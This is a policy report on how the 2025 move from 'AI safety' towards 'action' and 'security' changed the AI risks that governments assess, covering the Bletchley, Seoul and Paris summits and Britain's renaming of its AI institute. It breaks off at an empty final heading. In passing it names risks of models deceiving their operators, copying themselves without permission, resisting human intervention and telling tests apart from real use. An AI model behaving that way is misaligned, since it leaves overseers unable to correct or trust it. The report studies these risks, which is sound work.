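# How the 2025 turn from AI safety to innovation and security changed the risks governments assess

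## What governments meant by AI safety before 2025

Since 2023, governments have met at international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), and several have set up public bodies to study the harm it might do. The main subject of both is general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots and agents, which can do a wide variety of tasks. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. A commissioned assessment is a study of AI's risks or effects that governments order, fund or mandate. A body's remit is the written statement of what it is to study.

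For the first fifteen months, governments called most of this work "safety". In 2025, the Paris summit took "action" as its theme, Britain put "security" into the name of its testing body, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own. Whether the risks under study also changed depends on what "safety" had covered before.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed there to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published as host. New Zealand joined a year later.

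The Bletchley Declaration describes two groups of risk. One comes from frontier AI, where the signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Deliberate harm would come from misuse, and unintentional harm from control problems, in which a system does something other than what people intended. The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they added that frontier systems might amplify disinformation. They were concerned partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict.

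The other group concerns AI in daily life, in areas such as housing, employment, health and justice. The signatories listed human rights, fairness, accountability, transparency, bias, privacy and data protection, and called them all "critically important".

The signatories used "safe" to cover both everyday harms and frontier dangers. In their opening paragraph they asked for safe AI, by which they meant AI that is also "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". A biased hiring tool fails that standard, and so does a model that helps with a bioweapon. They called the frontier dangers "particular safety risks", which allows for safety risks of other kinds. But they also used the word more narrowly, listing "safety" as one everyday concern alongside regulation and human oversight. The only part of the declaration that committed anyone to further work was the agenda at the end, which was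 for "addressing frontier AI risk". For the everyday harms, the signatories mostly welcomed what other forums were already doing.

Before the summit, the UK government acknowledged in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the event, that AI safety had no universally agreed definition. It proposed defining it very broadly as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including physical, psychological and economic harms. But it limited the summit to misuse and loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. It argued that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were better left to domestic policy and existing international processes, such as those at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe.

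Critics objected to that choice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, wanted the summit to agree on a broad definition covering the full range of harms from many types of AI. It argued, partly on practical grounds, that testing a system before release or making its developer answerable for it helps against many different risks, so a broad definition need not take anything away from work on the extreme ones. That seems right about methods but is less convincing about staff and money, since testing a system for bias requires different experts from testing whether it can help with pathogens.

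Participants at the summit "expressed a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The government's notes from the first day, published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), show how much views differed between roundtables. The roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. The roundtable on AI in society concluded that known frontier AI already posed an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality.

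### The first review and the first institutes

The summit produced two kinds of institution. The first was an international evidence review, now called the International AI Safety Report. The host country commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) gave the review a "narrowly defined scope" on frontier AI and limited it to summarizing existing research, with no new material or policy recommendations.

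The second was the national AI safety institute. Britain launched one at the summit. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced another in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) while its secretary was attending the summit. Both institutes were to test advanced models, among other duties.

Fewer governments backed the testing than signed the declaration. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union, without China, met leading AI companies and agreed to work together on it. Their joint statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), refers to tests against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". National security was therefore part of the plan for government testing from the start, fifteen months before Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The 2025 turn must therefore have changed either the relative weight given to national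 security or the treatment of safety and societal risks.

### Seoul and the company commitments

South Korea and Britain held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They now described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". China did not sign, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation.

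Innovation joined the agenda here, and with hindsight some writers see this as the beginning of the 2025 turn. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a critical study of the language of AI executives, treats it as a subtle sign of the changing consensus. This reading has some merit, but the safety passages did not get weaker. In a separate statement, ministers of 27 countries and the European Union described severe risks more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. They named models that could meaningfully help non-state actors build chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. They also aimed to develop proposals, before the Paris summit, on the thresholds at which such risks become severe. Under the heading of innovation, they added copyright and AI's energy consumption, neither of which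 appears in the Bletchley Declaration.

The best-known result of Seoul came from companies. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, China's Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, made the voluntary promises preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text. Each company was to publish a safety framework, focused on severe risks, by the time of the Paris summit. The framework was to work in steps:

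1. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it.
2. It assesses its models, before release and where appropriate during training, to see how close they come to a threshold.
3. It explains what it will do to keep the risk below the threshold.
4. If nothing it can do is enough, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Bengio welcomed the promises announced in the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

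Four more companies signed up later, making twenty. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reports that only twelve had published a policy by March 2025, a month after the deadline. One of the twelve, from xAI, was still a draft. Of the other eight companies, six had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, according to METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

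No government ordered or paid for these frameworks, so they are not commissioned assessments, but they matter here because they made companies the first assessors of severe risk. They required much less on ordinary harms. On "societal risks", the signatories promised only to prioritise research. Some companies did more. OpenAI (2025), reporting on its commitments just before the Paris summit, described separate work on "non-frontier risks".

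### Safety and security

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for a drug dose and it gives one ten times too high. Somebody else asks the same model how to make a poison, and the instructions work. The model failed the nurse, though nobody wanted harm, while the harm from the poison comes from what the user wanted, and the model may have performed very well.

Engineers often distinguish safety from security by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintended failures to safety and intentional attacks to security, so the wrong dose is a safety problem and the poison is a security problem. The glossary of the first full evidence review, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), instead counts "being used for nefarious purposes" as a failure of safety, which makes both the dose and the poison safety problems. It reserves "security" for an AI system's resilience to technical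 interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's code.

In 2023, governments used "safety" to mean protection from harm of any origin, including both wrong doses and poisons. In 2025, they used "security" to mean protection from serious threats to the state and the public, chiefly weapons, cyberattack, crime and hostile foreign systems. This definition covers poisons but excludes wrong doses, even if wrong doses hurt more people. A government body that moves from safety to security can therefore continue much of its old work but stop assessing a whole class of harm.

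Loss of control is hard to classify as safety or security. It needs no attacker, so a rule based on intent would put it under safety. But a severe enough case would threaten the public as much as a weapon does, so a security body could reasonably claim it. A body's name alone does not show whether it covers loss of control, which is one reason to read its remit.

### Three kinds of assessment

Governments commission three kinds of study: shared scientific reports, joint evaluations, and the monitoring of AI harms and incidents. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the Seoul Declaration, mentions all three.

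An evidence review gathers published research and weighs it. For the nurse's problem, reviewers would collect the existing studies of medical errors by chatbots and judge how far they agree. A review can establish what experts know, where they disagree and what nobody has studied, but it cannot fill those gaps. It also goes out of date quickly. Writing of the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were so much stronger than earlier models' results that Bengio added a note to the front.

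Model evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers might put a thousand dosing questions to the chatbot and count the mistakes, or check whether its advice on poisons would help a novice. This produces new evidence, including of dangers that have not yet harmed anyone, but it cannot reliably predict what will happen outside the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second full edition of the review, call this the "evaluation gap" and report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. They cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The result shows striking ability but does not show how often criminals use AI in this way.

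Standing data collection means repeatedly recording the same thing, such as patients harmed by AI advice, reported frauds or jobs lost. Governments can use it to tell how common a harm is and whether it is growing, but only after the harm has begun. It was also the least developed of the three. Bletchley produced a review and testing institutes, whereas at Seoul monitoring was one item in a list of steps that "may" follow. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but still little systematic data on how widespread they are.

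Counting harms, testing models and reviewing evidence are poor substitutes for one another. If a government stops counting a harm, more model testing will not replace the count, and a later review will have less to summarise.

### Four labels for a risk

Comparing what governments assessed before and after 2025 requires a fixed rule. This report gives each risk one of four labels, based first on the assessing body's remit and then on its published work.

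| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Studied | The remit covers the risk, or the body has published work on it | Misuse of AI in biological attacks, at the 2023 summit |
| Excluded in writing | The body's own documents place the risk outside its scope | Copyright, in the 2026 edition of the evidence review |
| Not mentioned | The risk does not appear | The energy AI consumes, in the Bletchley Declaration |
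| Handed to another body | The documents name the risk and who should deal with it instead | Bias and mass automation, in Britain's plan for the 2023 summit |

"Not mentioned" is the hardest label to interpret, because the drafters may have left the subject out deliberately or never thought of it. "Handed to another body" needs following up, because being named does not oblige that body to act.

Checking a body's remit and checking its work can give different answers. The evidence review's narrow remit did not mention copyright, privacy or AI's effect on the environment, yet the January 2025 edition had a section on each. Work can also continue after a remit shrinks, since the staff and the tests they have built remain after a change of name, and a report may reflect decisions made the year before. Conversely, a promise can remain in place without being kept, as happened with the companies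 that signed at Seoul and then missed the deadline.

Published work is imperfect evidence too, especially for model evaluation. At Bletchley the governments planned to share their test results only where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", so an institute may be testing for a risk without telling the public. A chapter missing from an evidence review is much easier to interpret, because the review is written for publication.

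## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

### Why France chose "action"

Britain called the first summit in the series the AI Safety Summit. France hosted the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and called it the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron put Anne Bouverot, an engineer with a doctorate in AI, in charge of the preparations. In July 2024 she explained the name on the American podcast Washington AI Network (2024). She said safety tends to focus people on risks and so stops them from being "on the front foot". She said the name included "action" because governments had already met twice and now had to show that they were "not just meeting to meet".

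She gave that interview more than three months before Donald Trump won the US presidential election. France therefore had its own reasons for dropping the word, and at least this part of the 2025 turn did not start in Washington.

Bouverot's other reasons concerned whom the summits were for. She doubted that frontier models and red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) meant much to ordinary citizens, and wanted to talk about detecting cancer, improving education and dealing with climate change. She said that wherever she travelled, people asked for a share in AI, which in practice meant computing power, data and training. "Public interest AI" was therefore to be the summit's main result. She wanted to review companies' existing voluntary commitments rather than seek new ones, and hoped to move from promises to published standards.

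She still supported testing. She expected each country to keep its national security tests to itself, but thought everyone should have access to the results of other tests, such as those for privacy risks or for a model's ability in Spanish.

### Where safety sat in the programme

The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists five tracks of work: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trusted AI, and global governance. A French envoy led each track, and more than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and charities joined the working groups. India took part in all five and co-chaired the one on governance. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), addressed to member states, describes the summit's planned scope as broader than that of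 the previous two.

The organisers placed safety in the "trusted AI" track, which they planned would cover AI's effect on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use, the manipulation of information, and discrimination. They also promised to review what leading AI companies had already pledged. They scheduled a half-day side event in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts would practise handling a crisis.

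The programme included severe risks as part of one of its five tracks, but it did not include loss of control. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said there was no evidence of that risk. The Bletchley roundtable on the subject had been less sure about future models.

In the press kit, the organisers also explained how the summits fit together. They wanted to produce science, solutions and standards, and they credited Bletchley with starting the effort to reach a scientific consensus. Paris was to move on to open technical tools and common standards. This sequence is more reasonable for a field where the science is nearly finished than for general-purpose AI, where the evidence goes out of date so quickly.

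At the end of January 2025, France announced its own national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, INESIA. It coordinates existing public bodies, including the French cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. The word *sécurité* in its French name can mean either safety or security, so France did not have to choose between them. The summit's organisers left INESIA out of the press kit.

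### What the joint statement covers

The main text to come out of Paris was the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It is short and not legally binding. The signatories listed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
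- innovation, without concentrating the market in a few companies
- good effects on work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- international cooperation on governance

"Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second priority. The signatories returned to the subject near the end, in a paragraph on "Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity and working on transparency.

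Information integrity is the only specific danger in that paragraph. The statement contains nothing on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or models that deceive their users, and it does not use the term "frontier AI". Unlike the Bletchley signatories, the Paris signatories set no agenda for frontier risk. They also did not take up the thresholds for severe risks that ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose by the Paris summit.

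The statement also does not name the International AI Safety Report, which many of the same governments had backed and which came out on 29 January. According to the Council of the European Union, the European Commission showed drafts of the statement to member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted the final version on 4 February. The drafters had most of a week to add a sentence about the report and had known for over a year that it was coming, so lack of time does not explain the omission very well. Even so, *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the trade association techUK, lists the report's publication first among the summit's main results.

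A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This excludes military use, but a criminal asking a commercial chatbot for help with a pathogen would still fall within its scope, because the chatbot is a civil product. The footnote therefore cannot explain why the passages on misuse are missing.

The governments' statement also contained little about the promised review of company commitments, and it gave no count of the companies that had published a safety framework. At most twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had done so by the Paris deadline, judging by METR's count a month later. That July, the AI minister, Feryal Clark, was asked in Parliament how Britain would hold the companies to their commitments. She answered that the government expected companies to keep their agreements and that the AI Security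 Institute was discussing the frameworks with developers, but she did not name any company that had missed the deadline (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

### The studies that came out of Paris

The signatories backed three efforts to gather evidence: an observatory on AI's energy use, a network of observatories on jobs, and the planned United Nations scientific panel, to which they reaffirmed an earlier commitment. The energy observatory and the jobs network have since begun work.

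Ministers at Seoul had mentioned AI's energy consumption but had not set up a study of it. In Paris the signatories welcomed an observatory run with the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. The IEA's head, Fatih Birol, announced at the summit that the observatory would open on 10 April, Climate Action reported. The observatory publishes data on electricity use by data centres in each region and tracks how the energy industry uses AI, according to the IEA.

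The governments mostly endorsed work that the IEA had already begun. The agency launched its initiative on energy and AI in 2024, published a first large report in April 2025 and followed it up a year later. The summit's press kit had relied on a prediction that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023, but the IEA can now report what data centres actually used. Their electricity demand rose by 17% in 2025, while worldwide demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Demand from data centres that specialise in AI grew faster still.

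The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the electricity needed for each AI task is falling quickly. Total consumption will not necessarily fall, because more people are using AI and some of the new uses need a lot of power. The agency expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, although supply chain shortages make the highest near-term scenarios less likely.

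Tracking AI's electricity use is the kind of ongoing data collection that governments had mostly neglected after Bletchley. It is also unusually easy, because electricity companies already meter what they sell, whereas no one keeps a similar record of how often chatbots mislead patients.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, and the OECD jointly run the network of observatories. One member, a group of research labs, issued its first annual report, *AI@Work Labs* (2026), on the anniversary of the summit. The labs want to make the experience of workers and employees below management level more visible in debates about AI. They use qualitative methods to study how people adopt AI, live with it and negotiate over it in particular workplaces (*AI@Work Labs*, 2026). Officials from the ILO and the OECD were due to review the network's first year at a conference the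 same month, according to the programme published by Arborus (2026).

Gilbert Houngbo, the head of the ILO, gave delegates in Paris their main warning about work. Dawn's *Paris summit grapples with real-world impact of AI* (2025) reports him saying that AI was mostly replacing people in clerical jobs, which women hold more often than men, and that it was more likely to widen the gap between the sexes than to destroy jobs on a large scale at once. Testing that claim requires repeated counts of workers by occupation and sex. Workplace studies cannot show how many clerks have lost their jobs, though they can reveal things that employment statistics miss, such as a clerk who keeps her job but loses the part of it she was good at.

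Two other initiatives dealt more with building and coordination than with assessment. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Chile, founded a platform to fund and support public interest AI. France and two UN agencies led a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI with 91 partners, 37 of them technology companies, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

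### Vance's speech

The American vice president, JD Vance, spoke on the second day. He had not come to talk about AI safety, he told the delegates, but about "AI opportunity". The transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) sets out his four aims:

1. American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", and companies should build the most powerful systems in the United States with American chips.
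2. Governments should avoid excessive regulation, which could kill the industry as it takes off.
3. AI should stay free of "ideological bias", and American AI should not become a tool of censorship.
4. AI should create jobs and make American workers more productive.

US Vice President JD Vance's best-known line was that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Near the end of his speech he softened this a little, saying that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

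Vance spent much of his speech on the dangers of AI. He accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". These are security risks as governments used the term in 2025. He did not mention accidents or loss of control, and he rejected the fear that AI would replace human workers.

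Vance also used "bias" to mean political slant, whereas the signatories at Bletchley had meant unfair treatment. His example was an image generator that had depicted George Washington as black. Testing models for political slant means looking for different faults than checking whether a hiring tool rejects women, so a government could keep the word "bias" in a remit and still change what its staff measured.

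Vance also objected that the companies asking most loudly for safety rules are often the ones that already dominate the market, and said politicians should ask whom such rules would benefit. That is a fair question to put to any lobbyist, and it counts against some forms of regulation. It is hardly an argument against government testing, which lets officials check a company's claims about its own product.

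Supporters saw the speech as a change of direction for everyone. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, welcomed it as a rejection of European precaution. In *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), the law firm Mintz treated the four aims as a guide to the AI Action Plan that the White House was then preparing.

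Despite their contrasting tones, Macron and Vance both wanted faster growth in AI, but they differed over how much regulation it needed. In his closing address, which Vance did not stay to hear, Macron also said he wanted to cut red tape, but he insisted that people would not trust AI without some regulation, DW reported. France also used the summit to announce more than €109 billion of investment in AI.

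### The American and British refusals

The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, although both had signed the statements at Bletchley and Seoul. China, which had not signed at Seoul, signed in Paris.

Washington did not immediately explain why it had not signed the declaration, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says American officials reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateral governance and the references to inclusivity and diversity. This account is second-hand, but it fits what Vance said in his speech at the summit.

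Britain said publicly that it did not sign the statement because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". A government spokesperson gave these reasons on the day. The science minister Lord Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated them in nearly the same words two weeks later, as did Baroness Twycross (2025) in a letter to another peer that July. In March, Clark added that British negotiators had tried to agree wording that balanced opportunity with security but had not succeeded on every part. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce.

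Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the UK government disagreed with. The government's complaint about governance is hard to assess because ministers never said which passage they would have changed. Its complaint about security is stronger, since the Paris text mentions neither cybersecurity nor biotechnology, the chief worries at Bletchley.

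Many observers suspected that Britain was simply following the United States, speculation that Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), of the news service MLex, reported on the day. A Downing Street spokesman denied it, insisting "This isn't about the US", in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. But UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. The two explanations could both be true, since a government can sincerely object to a text and also be glad that its most important ally will not sign it.

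If the stated and reported reasons are right, the two governments had quite different objections. The Americans disliked too much of the statement's content, while the British wanted more about security.

### How many countries signed

Reports of the number of signatories vary between 58 and 63, mostly because they come from different hours and count different things.

The French presidency's first list, dated 11 February, has 73 numbered entries. Excluding international organisations, companies, charities and a second entry for Estonia leaves 57 countries. The version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website adds Cambodia, making 58 countries, together with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Figueiredo and Hersey gave the same figures that evening. The BBC reported "60 countries", so it must have counted the two unions as countries.

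The presidency said that day that others might still sign, according to Business Recorder. By 12 February it counted 61 countries, according to AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), so three had apparently joined late. Adding the two unions gives the 63 signatories that Climate Action reported.

### A missed opportunity?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement the company published. He predicted that AI systems would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on economic disruption, and on security risks, including the misuse of AI to make weapons and the dangers of powerful systems acting on their own. He asked governments to make companies disclose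 their safety plans and to help measure these risks, with help from outside evaluators.

Amodei's company sells the technology he was warning about, and as an American company it would benefit from his first request, that democracies lead in AI. His call for outside measurement is less self-serving, since evaluators might find problems with his own models. He also wanted governments to use their "much greater resources" to monitor AI's economic effects. The jobs network had roughly that purpose, so this complaint was already partly out of date when he made it.

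Bengio, who had just published the evidence review, had no such commercial stake. He supported the French effort to spread AI's benefits to more countries, but he argued that the possible harm from losing control of AI was severe enough to justify precautions before scientists agreed on its likelihood. This was his main disagreement with Bouverot, who wanted to work from whatever consensus existed. Her approach keeps governments from acting on speculation, but consensus about a new danger usually forms late, sometimes only after the harm has occurred.

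Several commentators were harsher. The columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the Paris statement "does almost nothing" to make AI safer and that most of its 799 words were about other things. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the British defence think tank RUSI accused the summit of turning to "boosterism" when it should have continued the work on frontier AI begun at Bletchley. David Leslie, who studies the ethics of AI, instead told Euronews (2025) that the summit had not gone far enough on inequality, particularly on fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries and on access to computing power.

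The summit's defenders replied that Bletchley had been too narrow. An essay published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, presents Paris as a welcome rebalancing after distant dangers had drawn attention away from present ones. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp had reservations about the summit as a whole, but they were pleased that AI's environmental impact had become an issue in international politics and expected it to remain one. Vance argued more broadly that such conferences had been "too risk averse."

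The Bletchley summit was deliberately narrow, and the energy figures show that Paris widened the agenda to include something worth measuring. But the wider agenda does not explain why the Paris statement omitted weapons and loss of control. The statement covered linguistic diversity and a World AI Conference, and it could have included a sentence on severe risks without dropping the energy observatory.

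A better defence of the summit is that severe risks were already being assessed elsewhere. Bengio's review existed, national institutes were testing models, and the Paris statement did not end either effort. This limits the damage, but governments in Paris set no next step after the review, agreed on no threshold and did not follow up on the companies that were late.

### Which risks the statement kept

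A summit has no permanent staff, so its joint statement is the closest thing to a remit for follow-up work. The labels below follow the statement, with notes where the summit's programme covered more.

| Risk | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use and environmental harm | Studied | An observatory with the International Energy Agency |
| Effects on jobs and working conditions | Studied | A network of observatories run by the ILO and the OECD |
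| Threats to information integrity | Studied | A promise to keep addressing them, without a named body or a date |
| Market concentration and copyright | Studied | Both are in the text, but without a study of their own |
| Cyberattack | Not mentioned | On the programme and the subject of a separate agreement, but absent from the statement |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not mentioned | The programme had only a general reference to serious risks from malicious use |
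| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Absent from the programme as well |
| Bias and privacy | Not mentioned | The text has only general references to ethics, human rights and gender equality |
| Military uses | Excluded in writing | The footnote on civil applications |

The label "studied" applies only loosely to the third and fourth rows, where the signatories named a concern but did not assign anyone to look into it. No risk fits the label "handed to another body". The signatories came closest with the UN panel, but they did not say which risks it should examine.

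The four rows marked "not mentioned" probably have different explanations. Bouverot had given a reason for leaving out loss of control, so its omission looks deliberate. Cyberattack and malicious use were on the programme until the summit opened, and more than 20 governments had joined the group that discussed them. The drafters may have thought a separate agreement was enough for cyberattack, but they gave no reason for leaving out weapons.

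## Britain renames its institute and narrows its remit

### The founding remit

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change. The same day, his department said the institute would not focus on bias. Both statements can be true only if the institute had already been doing little work on bias.

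On paper, bias was part of its job. The launch announcement of November 2023, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, describes a body that would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The fuller text is DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament. DSIT gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. Under the heading "Evaluation priorities", it listed four areas:

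- dual-use capabilities, such as helping criminals with cyberattacks, weapons or large disinformation campaigns
- societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy
- system safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards stand up to attack
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to intervene

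This remit was wider than the programme of the Bletchley summit. The UK government had left bias out of the summit on the grounds that it was a matter for other processes, but did not apply that argument to the institute until 2025.

DSIT defined AI safety as broadly as the government had before the summit, and used "security" only for protecting AI systems from attack or theft. Under these definitions, checking whether a chatbot would help somebody make a poison counted as safety work. Kyle later called the same work security, so some of the change was only in wording.

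The institute had no power to regulate, and it relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. DSIT said the institute would not declare any system "safe" or decide whether a company could release a model. The government had put £100 million into the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. DSIT promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed that much.

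### Bias tests before the renaming

The UK AI Safety Institute did test for bias, and published two results in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). One repeated an earlier study of image generators with a wider range of newer models. These models produced better pictures, but the stereotypes remained. For example, some still produced mostly non-white faces when researchers asked for "a poor white person".

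The other test was new. Researchers invented teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and then varied the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs, which stood in for social class. The model played the teenager's friend and recommended a career. The researchers chose careers because the harm from bad advice can be measured in lost earnings.

One of the teenagers liked French and history. When the parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

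The institute prepared these tests as demonstrations for the Bletchley summit and warned that they were not robust research. It gave figures for only one teenager, so the results do not show how common such gaps are. But the gap is very large, and the method needs few enough resources to repeat on every new model.

In the same document, however, the institute said it would build on the bias work by focusing on psychological and epistemic effects, meaning how AI changes people's feelings and beliefs. It put Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, in charge of societal impacts, and it no longer mentioned bias in its summary of that work. The institute was therefore already moving away from bias a year before the renaming, under a different government and before Donald Trump's return to office.

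### Kyle's letter to Parliament

Kyle explained the new name in a letter of 24 February 2025 to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on serious risks "with security implications", and named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

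Excluding freedom of speech is odd, because DSIT's 2023 evaluation priorities did not include it. They did include bias, privacy, manipulation and harm to democracy, and Kyle did not say what would happen to the last three.

Kyle's one clear addition was a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Its first subjects included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said reports of such material found online by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, had quadrupled in a year. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory on what frontier models could contribute to weapons research.

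Kyle told Onwurah that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". (Anyone can download and modify an open model, while a closed one stays on its developer's computers.) DSIT had already included open models in 2023, but the emphasis on where models came from was newer. In Munich, Kyle mentioned the surprise caused by the Chinese company DeepSeek and praised American companies for taking security seriously. He said that Britain had to scrutinise models from every country, and that the government would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly.

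He kept loss of control within the institute's remit. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In Munich he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Some early coverage missed this. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". The mistake was understandable, because the government's press release about the renaming does not mention loss of control.

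Kyle gave one argument of principle for leaving out bias. He said in Munich that the institute's staff were scientists who "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination," and that politicians should decide that.

He was right that somebody has to judge how much unequal treatment is too much, and that scientists have no special authority to do it. But the career test left that judgement to ministers. It showed only that the model gave very different advice to richer and poorer teenagers. The institute has since taken on subjects at least as contentious. For its study of political persuasion, researchers rated the accuracy of more than 460,000 claims about British politics.

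### Where Kyle sent bias

Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly.

As Kyle described them, neither programme would replace the institute's tests. The challenge helps people building remedies, and assurance helps organisations that want to use AI. Somebody would still have to measure how biased the newest models are, and Kyle did not say who. He gave no budget for either programme. He promised to keep Parliament informed about the institute's work but made no such promise about the programmes. Neither programme, as he described them, concerns freedom of speech.

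Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias in AI and had received no answer when his article came out. In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, a DSIT spokesperson later said the government was still committed to tackling bias by "supporting market innovation and regulators". This statement added regulators to the list of those responsible but did not name any.

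### Critics and replies

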